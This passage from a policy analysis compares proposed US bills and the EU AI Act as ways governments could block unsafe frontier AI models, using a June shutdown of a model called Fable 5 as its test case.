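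That was a realistic prospect on 12 June, given Amodei's argument that other models could produce the same results. If the NSA had already tried the bypass on difficult tasks, another day of testing would have added little. Officials also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group already had access to Mythos. If it did, waiting would have been more dangerous than the calculation suggests, because more of the risk might have fallen in the first few days.

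## What rules would let governments block unsafe models without punishing disfavoured companies?

Whether the Fable 5 shutdown did more good than harm depends mostly on test results that the public has never seen. A better law could have required officials to disclose those results, or at least show them to a neutral party. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since drafted several versions of one. Congress had passed none by early December 2026, though the European Union already has such a law.

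### What makes a restriction checkable

A restriction is checkable if people with no stake in the dispute can find out whether officials had good grounds for it. Six features make a restriction easier to check, and each has a drawback.

| Feature | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A published standard | Officials choosing a threshold to fit one company | It takes time to write, goes out of date and shows adversaries what officials look for |
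| Evidence tested by a body outside the dispute | Acting on an exaggerated or misunderstood finding | Days of delay, and more people learn about an unrepaired flaw |
| Notice and a chance to reply | Factual mistakes that the company could easily correct | Attackers can keep using the model during the exchange |
| Equal application | Restricting one lab for a weakness its rivals share | Officials have to test several models instead of one |
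| A time limit | A temporary measure turning into permanent leverage | Officials must make their case again while the danger may continue |
| Quick review | A bad order lasting until the damage is done | Officials must defend the order during a crisis, and secret evidence has to go to a judge |

What the standard requires matters as much as whether it is published. After the shutdown, Anthropic pointed out that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. Reddie argues that requiring perfect safeguards, which no developer can achieve, might rule out useful frontier models altogether. It would also do nothing to prevent favouritism, because if every lab is in breach, officials can choose which one to act against.

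Outside testing works only if the tester can finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in the main safeguard of a framework proposed by OpenAI, a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed CAISI would therefore delay almost no releases. The institute also notes that, because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

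Most of these drawbacks are greatest in the first hours of an emergency. A law can reduce them by letting officials act first and requiring them to give their reasons, present the evidence and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

### The proposals and where they stand

Dario Amodei published his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" on 10 June, two days before the Fable 5 order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted qualified third parties to test every frontier model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he patterned the system on the Federal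 Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they enter service.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been making since June. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

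Three other proposals come from members of Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November.

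According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Senate leaders of both parties have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that their draft also included a power to block models.

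The EU's AI Act has been law since 2024. It allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The table applies each set of rules to the events of 12 June as if it had been fully in force that day. The FRONTIER row uses the July text.

| Rules | Who would have decided | What they would have had to show | How fast | Appeal |
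|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order, as issued | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Same day | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary case of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Same day | Hearing at Commerce; courts only after a final order |
| Anthropic's bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Whenever the judge ruled | A higher court |
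| MONITOR Act | A regulator in Commerce | Grounds for refusing approval | Before the 9 June release | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, after government testing | Unacceptable danger; serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Before release, or at once in an emergency | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Normally at least ten working days; less if urgent | EU courts |

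### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

Under section 8 of the July text, Lutnick could still have shut down Fable 5 on that Friday. The section lets the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, before any technical assessment. He can also skip advance notice if he explains in writing why there was no time.

In the order, Lutnick would have had to describe the source of the danger with "reasonable particularity", state what would get the order lifted and, if a repair could remove the danger, describe the repair. Anthropic would have learned all this that evening instead of through two weeks of negotiation. Four congressional committees would have received a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days.

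Anthropic could then have asked Commerce to rescind the order. If it had applied on 13 June, Lutnick would have had to answer by 27 June, which is about when he began lifting the controls. It could also have asked for a hearing, with a decision due within 30 days. At the hearing, Commerce would have had to hand over everything Lutnick relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model offline for longer, Lutnick would have had to issue a final order with a written factual basis, publish it, and make a new finding every 90 days.

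The bill also sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of the ways the bill lists, such as by giving help with a cyberweapon "that is not publicly available". On the public evidence, Amazon's finding falls far short of this threshold. The bypass might have met it if, as the officials claimed, it opened Mythos 5's full abilities.

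The bill would have weakened Anthropic's main technical argument, that freely available models could do the same things. The bill excludes information that is already public, but only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic could reply that help from a free model is publicly available help, and a court would have to decide which clause mattered more. If Commerce won, officials could restrict one lab for a capability that all its competitors offer.

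The FRONTIER Act also leaves room for officials to punish a company they dislike. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except when a company claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A claim that one particular order was retaliation does not clearly fit that exception. Under the Act, the 18-day shutdown could have begun and ended without a judge considering whether officials were punishing Anthropic. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the finding, so a Secretary who publishes no methods has less to prove. The section also does not require the Secretary to test comparable models from other labs.

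The bill's boldest protection has a similar gap. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials tried to use another law for that purpose. But the rule depends on the reason for the restriction. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence and did not mention a catastrophe, so Anthropic would have had to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which is another argument about pretext. Officials' public talk of a cyberweapon would have helped it. The clause would not have affected the Pentagon's designation, because the Pentagon never claimed that Claude posed a catastrophic risk.

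Congress could close these gaps by adding a few sentences that let a judge hear retaliation claims immediately, require the same tests for comparable models, and cover any restriction based on what a model can do.

### Anthropic's bill

Under Anthropic's bill, Lutnick could not have halted Fable 5 on his own. He would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its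 users and the public.

Commerce would probably have lost on the evidence now public. It might have won if the results of the NSA's reported tests were as alarming as officials suggested, but it would have had to show them to the judge. The bill also bars any other federal department or officer from suspending a model, apparently whatever the reason, so it closes the gap in the FRONTIER Act more firmly.

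Of all the proposals, this one gives companies the most protection against a vendetta and the public the least protection. Federal judges can rule on emergency requests within hours, but a judge who has to decide a technical dispute from scratch may well want longer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the bill requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He thinks the bill probably makes it harder than it is now to get a court to restrict a model.

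The evaluators would also be weak. They would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

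In June Amodei asked for an agency that could block a model, whereas the October bill would let an agency ask a judge to block one. Anthropic's position on state law also changed. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, whereas the bill would override several state laws and is weaker than that proposal in important ways. Hashim attributes the change to the company's treatment by "a capricious executive branch". Having just had two models shut down in an afternoon, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, but the bill also serves its ordinary commercial interest in being hard to regulate.

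The same disagreement has affected the Senate talks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that a deal stalled because Anthropic objected. The company wanted labs to disclose risks publicly, but opposed giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

### Approval before release

Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June. The regulator could have considered the jailbreak that British testers had found, and any argument about it would have happened before customers depended on the model. A delayed launch does much less harm than a sudden shutdown, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed.

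But under a licensing system, an official can punish a company just by delaying its approval, without issuing an order or giving a reason. A deadline would help, although Congress would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. If the model is approved automatically, an understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through. If it stays blocked, officials can still use delay to punish companies. Publishing how long each lab waited would at least make favouritism visible. Hashim and his colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so its value would depend largely on whether the final text constrained officials or just gave them firmer authority.

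The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards producing evidence that outsiders could trust. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before companies used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government safety standards. If the same evaluators tested every lab's models, they could show whether a worrying capability was unique to one developer. In September, the AI policy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter that called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The bill would also satisfy these main demands.

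The bill's timing is a problem because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, while most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could halt a model without the standards and test results that are supposed to show whether they were right. Anthropic faced roughly this situation in June, but an order under the bill would have firmer legal authority. The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and that due process would have to start on the same day as the emergency powers.

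The draft would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a lab's models improve. If officials set these limits lab by lab rather than for all labs, they could slow down a company they disliked while its competitors caught up.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's law covers all general-purpose models and puts extra duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger.

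If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it can make any commitments the company offers there binding. A developer that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

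The Commission must give its exact reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to reply. In the Fable 5 case, that period would have run from 12 June to 26 June. The Commission can act sooner in urgent cases, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Anthropic could have appealed to the EU's General Court, but the decision would have stayed in force unless the judges suspended it.

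On paper this has most of the six features. Its main weakness is the standard, "necessary and appropriate", which gives the Commission wide discretion. The Commission is also a political body, and American officials already accuse it of targeting American companies. Its decisions apply only to the EU market, so it could not have turned off Fable 5 elsewhere.

### Who would control the regulator?

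A regulator needs expertise, and most of the experts work for the labs or hope to. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to innovative drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. On this view, a power to block models that fail a safety test could likewise prevent the release of open models.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators, with safeguards against industry capture. Evaluators would need a licence, would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and could lose the licence if models they approved turned out to be unsafe. An official auditor would report to Congress every year on their independence. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that specialist evaluators can adapt faster than a law full of technical detail, while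 Commerce steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill does much less to prevent capture by politicians. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the head of the new office and must consult that person before issuing an emergency order, but can ignore the advice. The title of a forum post on the bill, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, sums up a related complaint, which matters because a weak office is easy to overrule.

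Trahan's office offered a partial answer when it presented an earlier draft in June. State attorneys general would share the power to enforce the rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)). This helps if federal officials are too lenient, because a state can sue a lab they have spared, but it doesn't protect a lab they have singled out, because no state can lift a federal order.

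### Large firms, deferential courts and emergencies

Licensing tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Amodei of trying to lock in Anthropic's lead. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to avoid this by putting the heaviest duties on the largest labs. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need assessments by licensed evaluators. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office claims in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

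That is a fair answer for the assessments, but a small lab can still build a dangerous model, so the emergency power applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The objection is more serious for a system like MONITOR's, because a long wait for approval would be easy for Anthropic or Google to withstand but may put a start-up with a few months of cash out of business.

Courts are also a doubtful safeguard. Appeals under the FRONTIER Act would go to the D.C. Circuit, where a panel has already left it to the Pentagon to balance the risks of using Claude. Judges could overturn an arbitrary final order, which they normally can't do with an export order today, but they might still accept almost any prediction an official makes about security. A published standard would probably help more than a tougher appeal clause, because even a judge who won't second-guess how dangerous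 a model is can check whether the Secretary followed his own test and applied it to more than one lab.

Legal process can also be too slow, as critics of Anthropic's bill fear. If thieves were about to copy a model's weights, even a one-day court delay might be too long. Congress could let Commerce act alone for a few days, then require a judge's approval to continue. In June, that rule would have allowed the Friday shutdown, but Commerce would have had to defend it in court with evidence the following week.

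### The case for leaving officials free to decide

Some of the people who worry about these models would rather not limit officials' discretion at all. Any list of dangers that Congress writes now will leave something out. The FRONTIER Act's definition, for example, concerns deaths, injuries and property damage, so it fits poorly with foreign espionage, the danger Lutnick cited. Officials who discover a new threat cannot wait for Congress to amend a definition.

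Discretion also lets governments act quickly. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for a year and a half. The administration secured limits on GPT-5.6 by asking for them and ended them after about two weeks. Voters can also remove a president who misuses such powers, but they cannot remove a panel of experts.

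The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before they have proved their case, but not to excuse them from ever proving it. Voters cannot judge a decision whose grounds are secret. To cover unforeseen threats, Congress could allow a short-term order on any serious security ground, as long as the Secretary then had to state the ground and show the evidence to a judge.

### The case against any power to block

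The opposite view is that no government should have this power, because some official will eventually abuse it. Its supporters can point to the harm the June order did to defenders. The harms from AI have also been smaller than the bills assume. Bot Mutiny cites Politico's observation that none of last summer's incidents with AI agents appears to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Instead of blocking models, governments could punish people who use them to commit crimes and make developers pay for the harm their products do.

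Liability works well for harms a company can pay for afterwards, but not for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, which is the kind these bills are about. The absence of bigger disasters so far is weak evidence about more capable models.

In June 2026, Congress had given nobody a specific power to block AI models, but the government used an export rule written for other purposes to shut down two of them. Without a new law, it could do so again. Anyone who wants officials to have no such power therefore also needs a statute, one that forbids them to use export controls or procurement law to block models.
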